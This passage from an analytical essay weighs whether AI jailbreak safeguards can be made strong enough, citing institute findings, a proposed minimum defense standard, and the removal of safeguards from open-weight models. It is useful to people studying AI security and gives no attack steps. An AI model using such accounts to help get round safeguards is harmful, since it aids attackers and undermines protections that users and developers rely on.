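Optimists can point out that the weakest models have flaws that developers know how to fix. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort developers put into them. FAR.AI goes further and argues that every weakness it found has a defense that another company already uses. It has proposed a minimum standard based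 on those defenses, which governments could require when they buy AI systems.

If other developers met that standard, attackers would have fewer easy alternatives. The leading companies would only have to keep attacks difficult long enough for defenders to use the new abilities first, rather than make jailbreaks impossible. In July, OpenAI argued that this was a good time for defenders to do so, because its models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks.

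Skeptics can reply that this advantage was already shrinking when Astra reached the "Critical" level less than two months later. The gap between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity has also narrowed. A shared minimum standard would not solve this problem, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The companies that have invested most still release models that experts can break in hours, so more investment may only increase the time an expert needs from minutes to a day or a week.

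The evidence of progress also comes from testers who report what they find. UK AISI's figures and OpenAI's refusal rates would not include a jailbreak that a criminal group kept secret. Skeptics can add that software flaws can stay secret for a long time. In RAND's results, others had found only about 6% of the stockpiled flaws after a year.

The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Needing seven hours of expert work or thousands of accounts is a serious obstacle for someone acting alone with little technical skill. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist such lower-skilled attackers. A well-funded group can pay for the experts and the accounts, and may need only one jailbreak that lasts as long as its project.
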